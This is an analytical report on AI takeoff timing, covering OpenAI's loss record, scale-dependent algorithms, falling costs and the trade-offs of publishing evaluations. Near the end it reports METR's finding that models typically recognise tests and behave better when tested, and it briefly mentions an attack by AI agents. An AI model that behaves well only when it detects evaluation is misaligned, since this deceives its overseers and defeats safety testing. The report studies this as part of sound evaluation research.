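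OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that the models gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. The speedup ranges from about four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

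One explanation is that AI has sped up the research. The break comes in the period when METR found that AI was making a large contribution to progress at Anthropic. If this explanation is right, the record shows the start of the feedback loop and has little to do with overhang.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers another explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, it finished a model known internally as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The base model that gw thinks is behind GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months later, enough time for one large training run. So OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then moved quickly to larger runs using chips it already had. gw doesn't claim this is certain,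 but thinks any competing explanation has to do better.

Several facts fit this account. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025 with a loss similar to GPT-5.5's. Some of the recent fall therefore only returned loss to a level OpenAI had already reached. The scale of training also rose. In an interview that the Chinese journalist 卜 summarised in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, Brockman said that Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 chips.

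Anthropic is a useful comparison because its pretraining did not stall in the same way. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

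If stored ideas and chips explained everything, Anthropic's curve should show no break. If AI assistance did, Anthropic's break should be about as clear as OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses AI heavily in its research. The evidence so far suggests that both contributed and that the stall made OpenAI's break look sharper. This evidence is tentative because the two companies measured loss on different data, and METR warns against comparing the figures directly.

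The measurements are also in doubt. Toby Ord was concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it did not correct for that, the change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the earlier trend look too flat, but it couldn't have caused a fall in 2026. Newer models may also do better simply because developers train them on more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested 19 models with published weights on code, web text and a mixture of other data, and found that the choice of test data hardly affected the relation between loss and capability. This weakens the concern about code, though OpenAI's models could behave differently.

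Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods. It wouldn't show whether people had found those methods during the stall or AI had helped find them in 2026, so OpenAI would also have to publish when it discovered the methods.

The next year or so of results will also help show whether OpenAI was mostly catching up. If it was, the fall in loss should slow once the stored ideas and chips are used up, to roughly the 0.05 a year that METR's two slopes give when averaged over the whole four years. A fall that stayed near 0.156 a year would point to a lasting cause such as AI assistance. The slowdown had not obviously begun by November, since OpenAI has an internal model with an even lower loss than GPT-6.2.

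### Why the break in loss was not a jump in capability

A sudden fall in loss matters for takeoff only if capability rises with it. According to Techkoll, there was no matching jump in broad measures of capability, either in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, or in METR's index. METR discussed this discrepancy in a research note on 5 December.

METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning before an answer. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes, and OpenAI's models have relied on this skill and lower loss in different proportions over time. The researchers present this only as a possible explanation, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

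There is good evidence that a model's capability can improve while its loss stays about the same. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from its successes. Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed loss rises by 6.9 ECI points a year, about half the rate of 13.3 points a year at the frontier of such models.

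In a comment added in late 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. nostalgebraist asks whether the Anthropic acceleration that METR found is just the result of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year late, rather than of AI doing research.

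Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this, finding that capabilities began to improve faster when developers started using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute for each answer. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, perhaps because that test allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But nostalgebraist's argument uses sparse public scores, while METR's estimate of AI's contribution also uses Anthropic's internal data.

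OpenAI's capability scores accelerated in 2024 while its loss was nearly flat, and its loss fell quickly in 2026 without a matching acceleration in capability. If gw is right about the stall, OpenAI caught up in pretraining within months, faster than any case found in the search for overhang in other technologies. But OpenAI had kept improving its models by other means, so it had less catching up to do in capability than in loss.

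Stein-Perlman doubts that a company unable to scale up training would turn its effort to other improvements. OpenAI did make large gains elsewhere while pretraining stalled, though it might have pursued them anyway. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore delay AI less while it lasts, and lead to a smaller jump when it ends than one would expect from the stored chips and methods. A halt on all capability research would block those other improvements too, so the OpenAI case is weak evidence of how fast developers would catch up after one.

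## Algorithmic progress: whether finding ideas sooner leaves fewer for later

Takeoff can also draw on ideas that nobody has found yet. Finding one of them early makes takeoff start sooner, but it also makes takeoff slower because one fewer easy gain is left. However, many ideas also reduce the compute needed to run AI. If developers already have such an idea when takeoff begins, they can run more AI researchers on the same chips, which makes takeoff faster.

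### When each effect wins

Suppose the number of chips is fixed, and takeoff requires 12 months of progress at the pace AI researchers set when it begins. One idea is still missing. It would advance capability by *k* months of that progress at once, and it would multiply the pace of research by *p*, because more AI researchers could run on each chip. If nobody finds it beforehand, AI researchers find it *t* months into takeoff, which then lasts

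*t* + (12 − *t* − *k*) / *p* months.

If people find the idea before takeoff, its capability gain goes into reaching the start threshold, and takeoff lasts 12/*p* months. Comparing the two, early discovery makes takeoff longer if

*k* > *t* × (*p* − 1).

The left side is the jump that AI researchers no longer get during takeoff. The right side is the extra research that a larger workforce does in the months when it would otherwise have lacked the idea. In the table, a *p* of 1.5 stands for twice as many AI researchers, some of whom duplicate each other's work or wait for chips to run experiments.

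| What the idea does | *t* | Takeoff if AI finds it during takeoff | Takeoff if people find it before | Effect of early discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves capability only (*k* = 2, *p* = 1) | 1 | 10 months | 12 months | 2 months longer |
| Cuts running costs only (*k* = 0, *p* = 1.5) | 1 | 8.3 months | 8 months | 0.3 months shorter |
| Cuts running costs only (*k* = 0, *p* = 1.5) | 4 | 9.3 months | 8 months | 1.3 months shorter |
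| Does both (*k* = 2, *p* = 1.5) | 1 | 7 months | 8 months | 1 month longer |
| Does both (*k* = 2, *p* = 1.5) | 4 | 8 months | 8 months | None |
| Does both (*k* = 2, *p* = 1.5) | 8 | 9.3 months | 8 months | 1.3 months shorter |

Finding an idea early slows takeoff most when AI researchers would otherwise have found it almost at once, and speeds takeoff up when they would have struggled without it.

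Finding an idea early may not be worthwhile even if it lengthens takeoff. If progress before takeoff is a third as fast as during it, an idea worth two months of progress during takeoff is worth six months now. In the fourth row, early discovery then brings arrival six months closer and adds one month to takeoff. By the break-even rule, that is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth more than six months before it. If people would have found the idea shortly before takeoff anyway, neither effect changes takeoff.

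### Language model agents as a test

Christiano guessed that half of each day gained from work on language model agents would be lost later, and enough has happened since 2023 to test part of his reasoning. He expected new money to use up the easy gains in agent design, and he doubted that any single discoverer mattered much. OpenAI staff had discussed chain-of-thought prompting before the company trained GPT-3. He thought the technique spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and because prompting this way didn't yet work very well.

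Christiano expected agents to improve mainly through designs that people can follow, in which a program splits a task into steps and a language model does each one. He predicted a growing gap between models that answer immediately and models that reason first, use tools or split up the task. He gave a 50% chance that splitting a task among separate model runs, each seeing only its own part, would help about as much as chain of thought. He expected training agents end to end, by rewarding them for completing whole tasks, to make at most a marginal difference.

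Habryka replied that he had been looking for a task where splitting up the work beat a well-written prompt, but knew of none. AutoGPT, a popular program that splits up work this way, did not work. He expected more end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments to be the fastest route to capable agents.

Habryka was right about the method, which Christiano misjudged. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, reinforcement learning on chains of thought has probably produced the largest leap in AI performance of the last few years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, although these models cost much more to run. But the gains came from improving the reasoning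 models do before answering, which Christiano had correctly expected to become more important.

His forecast about splitting up tasks is harder to assess. Developers now run large numbers of agents in parallel, but Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that this will make AI dramatically more capable.

The money did come. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Developers have probably now surpassed most of what extra work on agents in 2023 could have achieved, partly by finding the same improvements and partly by replacing hand-designed steps with training. Either way, the lead from that extra work would be gone by now, which fits a clawback well above zero. But the lead would have disappeared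 before the start threshold, so on this evidence faster work on agents in 2023 would have made arrival slightly earlier and left takeoff unchanged.

Starting on reasoning models sooner might not have helped much either. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and Forethought notes evidence, though only suggestive, that it works very poorly or not at all below a certain scale. So the idea may not have worked until chips made training at that scale practical.

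### Ideas that pay only at scale

An algorithm is scale-dependent if its benefit grows with training compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested for this in small language models by comparing the Transformer, the now-standard design introduced in 2017, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The researchers' fitted curves imply that the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

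They then extrapolated to training runs of the size developers used in 2023.

| Change since 2012 | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Does the gain grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | No |
| All together | About 3,360-fold | Mostly |

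The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. In small training runs, all the improvements the researchers considered together yield less than a 100-fold gain.

Some of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas is therefore one old idea becoming more valuable. A series of ever larger Transformers of the same design becomes about 63% more efficient each year compared with an LSTM, but no more efficient compared with an ordinary Transformer.

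The totals are uncertain because the largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. If the gap between the two designs' slopes is 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from about 485-fold to 36,000-fold, though scale-dependent changes still make up most of it. Using an earlier version of the figures, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every seven months from 2017 to 2025, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Nearly all of the progress at that fixed scale comes from the Transformer itself.

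If an idea is useful only at large scale, restricting chips also delays its benefits. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Suppose an idea doubles training efficiency today and gains value with scale as the Transformer did. After three more years of such growth, the idea would improve efficiency almost eightfold, but if training runs stopped growing, it would still only double efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute make such ideas harder to discover, because they look unimpressive in small tests.

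As compute grows, the same ideas become hard to miss. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer. With today's compute, even a badly built one would be perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so somebody would soon notice. The mistaken balance between model size and training data is a real example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, suggests that the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and that researchers corrected it soon after it began to matter. Finding the mistake years earlier would therefore have gained little.

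In the formula above, growing compute increases *k* for an idea that stays undiscovered, and also makes the idea less likely to remain undiscovered until takeoff begins. It also gives reason to expect less from limits on research while training runs are still growing.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek, which was short of hardware, found algorithms that gave frontier performance without frontier compute. Researchers may have concentrated on ideas that help at large scale because they expected more chips every year. If chips were limited, they could turn to ideas that work in small training runs, and the historical record may understate how many of those remain.

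### Progress on a fixed number of chips

Scale-dependent ideas may have inflated estimates of *r*, because compute grew quickly in the years those estimates cover but would hardly grow in a software-driven intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works through the problem with invented numbers.

A company trains one model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and another in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. With its 2025 methods, it would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. With a fixed number of chips, the company could have used only 10^25 operations in 2026. The old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, so the gain would have been 2.5 times. This second figure is the right one for estimating *r*.

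Davidson concludes that the bias is real but probably small, because companies are likely to compare their methods with those of a few months or a year before, when training runs were only a little smaller. A comparison with the LSTM would exaggerate progress much more. Still, most estimates of *r* are close to 1, so even a small bias could determine whether an estimate falls above or below 1. Going from 3.3 to 2.5 reduces the rate of progress by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, which would turn an *r* of 1.2 into 0.9. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed for the second calculation.

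The choice of evidence makes an even larger difference. Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 combines four measures of how fast efficiency improves. Three are between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth counts only the improvements that don't depend on scale, and is about 1.09-fold. Using only the fourth measure would put *r* at about 0.1. That is too pessimistic, because a scale-dependent idea still helps when the number of chips is fixed, although its benefit stops growing.

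Forethought points out that scale-dependence could even make an intelligence explosion more likely. Each increase in compute may make new ideas usable, so a takeoff that begins with very large training runs might have many ideas left to find. Estimates based on past progress with smaller computers would then be unreliable, and could be too high or too low.

### How fast a given capability gets cheaper

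The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computing each one needs. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

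The price of an AI capability falls fastest when it is new, by 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. If the first Automated Coder follows this pattern and its price reflects the computing it needs, the same chips could run almost three times as many copies after three months. But Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition lowers the price. A commenter asked how much of the fall comes from investors covering AI companies' losses.

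Better algorithms explain only part of the fall in prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) studies models with published weights, where competition keeps prices close to costs, and divides out the effect of cheaper hardware. Tadepalli gives the result as 3.2-fold a year. At Tadepalli's rate of growth in research staff, that implies an *r* of about 1.4, while 13-fold would imply about 3. Treating the whole headline price fall as algorithmic progress would therefore lead someone to expect a far more explosive takeoff than the evidence supports.

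Even the 3.2-fold figure may not come mainly from new algorithms. The February 2026 post attributes most of it to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, so small models improve as the largest ones do. If this is right, nobody can bring these savings forward without also building the larger models sooner.

The same post looks at nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold difference. The post roughly attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, five to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to engineering and eight to better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that most software progress might be progress in data quality. Companies can pay experts for data or have AI produce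 it, so progress from better data depends more on money and existing models than on anyone having an idea early.

### Cheaper models and more capable models

In Tadepalli's model, AI researchers must become cheaper to run and must also learn more kinds of task, and these are separate inputs. Which one matters more depends on how much AI labour a company already has. The table applies the model's formula for research output to a company where AI can do 90% of research tasks. It uses Tadepalli's central assumption about how far strength in one task can make up for weakness in another.

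| AI labour compared with the human staff | Rise in research output if AI costs half as much to run | Rise if AI learns half of the tasks it can't yet do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 83% | None |
| 100 times as much | 52% | 34% |
| 1,000 times as much | 20% | 149% |

Spreading AI labour over more tasks gains nothing when that labour is scarce, but when it is plentiful, the tasks that only people can do delay all the others.

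Tadepalli expects efficiency to be a tighter limit than capability. No intelligence explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved slowest, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest. Tadepalli therefore suggests that policymakers who want to slow AI could focus on efficiency before capability. At the central estimate, reducing the returns to efficiency research by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model. At the top of the estimated range, the reduction would have to be about 60%, so 6% is not a safe basis for a rule.

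It would also be hard to write a rule separating efficiency from capability. In this model, doing a familiar task better counts as efficiency, though most people would call it a gain in capability. An AI with better research taste than any person would likewise count as more efficient, and the model leaves out the possibility that such an AI drives an explosion by itself.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a reason to doubt that capability gains already raise research productivity enough for progress to keep accelerating. By its rough calculation, that would take a 15% rise in productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's engineers reported in April that Claude made them four times as productive, which the paper considers too high. Even that figure works out to only about 9% a point over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since early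 2025. But an average over that period is a poor guide to the latest models, whose effect on research is probably larger.

The two kinds of work should still be sorted differently by default. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that more training compute drives most progress at the frontier, and that technical improvements have their largest effect below it, where they make existing capabilities cheaper. Such improvements have little effect on when AI first reaches the start threshold, except by making today's AI research assistants cheaper. They shorten takeoff if the savings still apply to the models in use at that point. Many savings won't shorten it, because developers cut costs so quickly after each new capability appears that they would soon have found the same savings anyway or replaced them.

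Work that makes models more capable brings arrival closer, but it can either speed takeoff up or slow it down. A reasoning method that gets models to the start threshold sooner but is expensive to run tends to slow takeoff, because developers can run fewer AI researchers at first. Teaching AI a research task that only people could do tends to speed takeoff up if AI would otherwise have been slow to learn it. The clearest example of an idea that shortens takeoff is a method that makes any model cheaper to run and that AI researchers would take a long time to find themselves.

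## Evaluations and published information about capabilities

Developers work faster when they know what their models can't yet do. Investors, rivals and governments also act on this knowledge, so measuring AI can change the pace of AI development even though a test doesn't change the model being tested. An evaluation is a test of an AI system's abilities or behaviour, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems.

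### How measuring AI changes its pace

Evaluations speed up AI development when impressive results attract investment, when disappointing ones help researchers see what to fix, and when developers train models on a benchmark's tasks or similar ones. But results can also lead developers to take precautions and governments to pass laws, and they can trigger limits that apply once AI reaches a measured level of capability.

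| What people do with the evaluation | When it acts | Arrival | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest more | Mostly before the start threshold | Sooner | Faster if the money adds chips that nobody would otherwise have bought |
| Fix the weaknesses it reveals | Before and during takeoff | Sooner | Faster if the weakness would have lasted into takeoff |
| Train models on its tasks | Once models sometimes succeed at them | Sooner if the tasks teach coding | Faster if they teach research skills that AI would otherwise lack |
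| Take precautions | When a result reveals a danger | Little change | Slower only if the precautions use up time or chips |
| Pass laws | Often years later | Later if the law is already in force | Slower if the law still applies |
| Apply a limit tied to capability | When a model reaches the stated level | No change if the level is at or above the start threshold | Slower |

Publishing an evaluation can therefore shorten the time before takeoff and lengthen takeoff itself. Suppose publication brings both thresholds 10 days closer, but might also lead to a rule that delays developers by 30 days during takeoff. If a day during takeoff is worth two days before it, as Christiano guessed, the delay is worth 60 days before takeoff. Publication then breaks even if the chance of the rule is one in six. If days before and during takeoff are worth the same, the chance has to be one in three. This calculation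 leaves out any benefit from better precautions.

### Christiano's case for sharing

In 2023, Christiano argued that ARC Evals, the evaluation team that later became METR, should publish its tasks, its results and detailed descriptions of what language model agents did well and badly. He was even willing to share small improvements in agent design when they were hard to separate from the results. The team had asked him to make this case. He ran its parent organisation and had already encouraged its work.

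He argued that underestimating AI is dangerous even for careful developers, who might spend too little on security or wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. He also argued that evidence of what AI can do would prompt governments to act. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut risk by "tens of percent", with most of the benefit coming in the following few years, while people could still be taken by surprise. He expected dangerous abilities to become obvious later anyway.

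He weighed this against the harm from faster progress, and made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large. For example, if better understanding cut risk by 20%, faster progress would add back only 2–4%.

He had several reasons for thinking the cost was small:

- Developers would later lose part of any time they gained (the clawback described earlier).
- The people most eager to build AI were already short of chips, money and trained staff, so making more people eager would add less and less.
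- Researchers who use language models every day already have a good sense of their abilities. Published results mostly inform everyone else, including governments.
- Recent progress had come mainly from larger training runs and general efficiency, which don't depend on a detailed picture of what models can do.
- So many things affect the pace of AI that few of them can matter much. Christiano thought that if you added up everything people blamed for speeding AI up, you would explain far more than 100% of the variation.

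The guess could be several times too high without changing his conclusion, but he admitted that the benefit was hard to quantify because nobody has a good measure of understanding.

One reader feared that publishing evaluation scores would make AI companies compete for the highest one, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all the models. ARC Evals replied that it had published only the number of agents that completed each task, which also makes companies harder to rank. Either method lets the public learn what AI can do without showing investors which company is ahead. Another reader thought evaluators could safely try anything that others were about to try anyway, but should be more careful about building a better agent than anyone else would have built.

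### Cotra's survey

Later in 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, planned to pay researchers for better measurements and forecasts of what language models could do in the real world. Cotra expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits would outweigh that harm. The worry was the "unilateralist's curse": if many people can each take a risky step alone, the step will be taken even if only one of them wrongly thinks it is good.

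Cotra sought the views of 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI for several years, and chose them to cover the field's main schools of thought. She sent them a one-page summary of the risks and benefits and a longer description of the projects. She asked them whether the plan would do good or harm, ignoring what else the money and time could achieve, and 30 replied.

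| Overall view of the plan | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Leaning positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

They were less sure at first. Asked for their immediate instinct, 16 liked the plan and 11 felt torn.

Nate Soares was one of the four who had no idea. He thought people probably needed to see AI's capabilities, but that evaluations could give a false sense of security and might miss the real problems. He thought even good evaluations might achieve little, because he knew of no workable plan for responding to their results. He preferred to put hard limits on AI immediately and use evaluations to help set and check them.

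Oliver Habryka leaned positive, depending on what the money paid for. He thought that spending $5 million to train frontier language models on many game environments would be bad, but that smaller projects that adapted existing models for less than $1 million were probably good on balance.

The survey showed that Cotra wasn't acting against the view of the people she asked, since 25 of the 47 would have favoured the plan even if all 17 who didn't reply had opposed it. It is much weaker evidence that they were right, because Cotra chose them and wrote the briefing, and they belonged to a small field in which people read and influence one another, although 25 of them said their views were largely independent. They also gave one verdict on the whole plan. Someone who expected a lot of acceleration but even larger benefits would have given the same answer as someone who expected hardly any acceleration,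 so the survey doesn't measure how far evaluations move either threshold.

Open Philanthropy reported in 2025 that the British and American AI safety institutes had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release using several benchmarks its grants had funded. But it warned that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role governments and companies expected them to play.

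### Benchmarks as training material

Christiano named more investment and better-aimed research as the two main ways for information to speed AI up. He didn't discuss training on the tasks themselves, which has since become more important because so much progress now comes from reinforcement learning. Such training relies on automatic checking, which is available in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America. Automatic checking also makes a benchmark easy to score, so a convenient test is often convenient training material too. Habryka's objection to funding large training runs on games came closer to this concern than anything on Christiano's list.

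There is little direct evidence of how much benchmarks have contributed, because companies seldom publish what they train on. For example, when FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, first appeared, leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. OpenAI soon reported that o3 had solved 25%. According to Open Philanthropy, OpenAI had access to the benchmark, ran the test itself and let o3 use much more computing than earlier models. Access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the extra computing may explain part of the gain, so it is difficult for outsiders to tell how much the benchmark contributed.

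Open Philanthropy asked applicants to keep some of their tasks private and compare scores on the private and public ones. That comparison would expose a model that had learned the public answers, but it wouldn't stop a company from studying the public tasks and paying people to write thousands more like them.

Tests of how well AI does AI research were among those Open Philanthropy wanted most. Such tests would warn people that takeoff was near, but good AI research tasks could also bring it nearer if developers trained AI on them. If takeoff is defined as starting at the Automated Coder, training on coding tasks mainly affects the arrival date. Training in research taste could also shorten takeoff, unless developers would have found equally good tasks by then anyway. They probably would have found many, since they can afford to write their own.

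### Why capability is getting harder to measure

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. By February 2026, leading models could do nearly all the tasks METR used to measure it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee doubted that colleagues could write enough new software tasks to keep measuring the true horizon until the end of the year.

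Longer tasks are expensive because someone has to measure how long people take to do them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the work of designing the tasks. METR also has too few staff to test every model. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that it may publish some measurements late or skip a model release.

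Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Progress on some abilities was still exponential. METR had added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, whose length it had to estimate. In the test mentioned earlier, where models designed new evaluations, METR's researchers had to score the answers themselves. Tasks like this are slower and more expensive to mark, but that also makes them less useful for training until someone automates the marking.

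Some of the uncertainty in time horizons comes from the figures for how long tasks take humans. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the results allowing for errors in these figures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that is about five months of progress. A rule that takes effect when AI can do tasks of a certain length might therefore start about five months too early or too late, which is a serious error if takeoff lasts only a year.

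Benchmarks may also overstate how well AI does ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. With a four-month doubling time, a 33-fold gap is about 20 months of progress. The two kinds of figure cover different tasks, so the gap isn't purely an error in the benchmarks. *METR time horizons now 10x year* had already warned that the rapid trend could be an artefact of the tasks METR chose. Publishing more information, as OpenAI and Google did, can make AI look less advanced and might then reduce investment.

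Testing people alongside AI has its own difficulties. METR's trial of how much AI speeds up software developers probably understated the speed-up, because some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, when they expected AI to help with that work. Developers had also begun running several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

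More worryingly, METR reports that models typically recognise when they are being tested and behave better as a result. A developer who assumed otherwise would make the mistake Christiano warned about in 2023. But the finding also supports Soares, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could give its developer false confidence. METR is considering highly realistic simulations and ways to detect when a model is thinking about being tested, though it doesn't know whether simulations can be made realistic enough.

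Christiano expected dangerous abilities to become clearer with time, which would make publishing evaluations less important. That has only partly happened. AI's general progress is now obvious, but the exact level of its capabilities is harder to establish than it was in 2023, and a limit tied to capability depends on knowing that level.

### Embedded evaluators and the decision to disclose

Outsiders can learn more by working inside a company, as METR did for its assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing information. Anthropic's redactions covered most of the key evidence, and the company said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

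This arrangement separates a conclusion from the details behind it. Governments and safety researchers can act on the news that AI has doubled the pace of research, while rivals would learn more from how Anthropic did it. The news alone might still encourage rivals to use more AI in their own research. The public has to trust METR's conclusion without seeing those details. Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that tighter security would make outside access even harder.

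OpenAI made a different choice less than three weeks later, when it published the pretraining loss of its models. Pachocki acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but argued that the industry's urgent need for shared safety measures mattered more. OpenAI wanted loss to become a common metric that companies could use to set limits.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham published their analysis of the record within two days. Don't Worry About the Vase called on Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish their own figures, and Anthropic released a loss curve 12 days after OpenAI did. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure encouraged Anthropic's, though Anthropic may already have been planning it.

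OpenAI probably gave away less than it might seem. Rivals can learn from a list of losses how far OpenAI has come but not which methods it used, and they can't compare their own models directly because OpenAI measured the losses on its own code. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. But rivals can see from the record that large improvements in pretraining are still possible, and a company that had given up on them might try again. It could use chips it already had, so the effect might arrive within months. Given forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, that could be before or after the start threshold. Any agreed limit would probably come around the same time, so the net effect on takeoff depends on whether companies adopt one.

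People also disagree more broadly about how much rivals gain from such disclosures. In an online debate about secrecy in AI companies, one participant had once feared that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but now thought they would race as hard as they could anyway. A sceptic replied that publishing internal measurements and giving outsiders access to models would point rivals towards the right research and help them raise very large sums. The sceptic also thought information should ideally flow from reckless companies to careful ones, but transparency could send it the other way if careful companies are also the best at keeping secrets. Another participant answered that investors and people in the industry basically know what is happening already, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it.

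That last argument is close to Christiano's, and events in 2026 support part of it. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the technology world as eagerly following each update to METR's graph. According to Mowshowitz, many people came to expect advanced AI sooner after the Anthropic assessment. Cotra thought the assessment was the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. It also surprised some specialists, so published evaluations inform people inside the field as well as outside it.

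There is much less evidence on how much publication speeds AI up. Nobody has measured how much investment METR's graph attracted, or how much faster rivals moved because of it. Anthropic evidently thought that some of METR's evidence would help competitors, but it also has a commercial reason to keep its research secret. Christiano's claim that publication teaches people a great deal is better supported than his claim that it hardly speeds AI up, and nobody has tested his ratio of 5 to 10.

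### Whether people act on the results

The benefits Christiano describes also depend on people responding to what they learn. Sixteen companies have at least promised to respond, by signing safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Open Philanthropy cites these as part of the move towards "if-then commitments", in which a developer agrees to take steps such as pausing training or improving security if its models reach a stated level of capability. These promises are an answer to Soares's complaint that nobody had a plan, though companies may not keep them.

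Measurement may have helped change Amodei's mind in 2026, but it is hard to say how much. One of his two reasons was AI's contribution to its own development, which METR later measured. The other was the attack by AI agents, which nobody needed an evaluation to notice.

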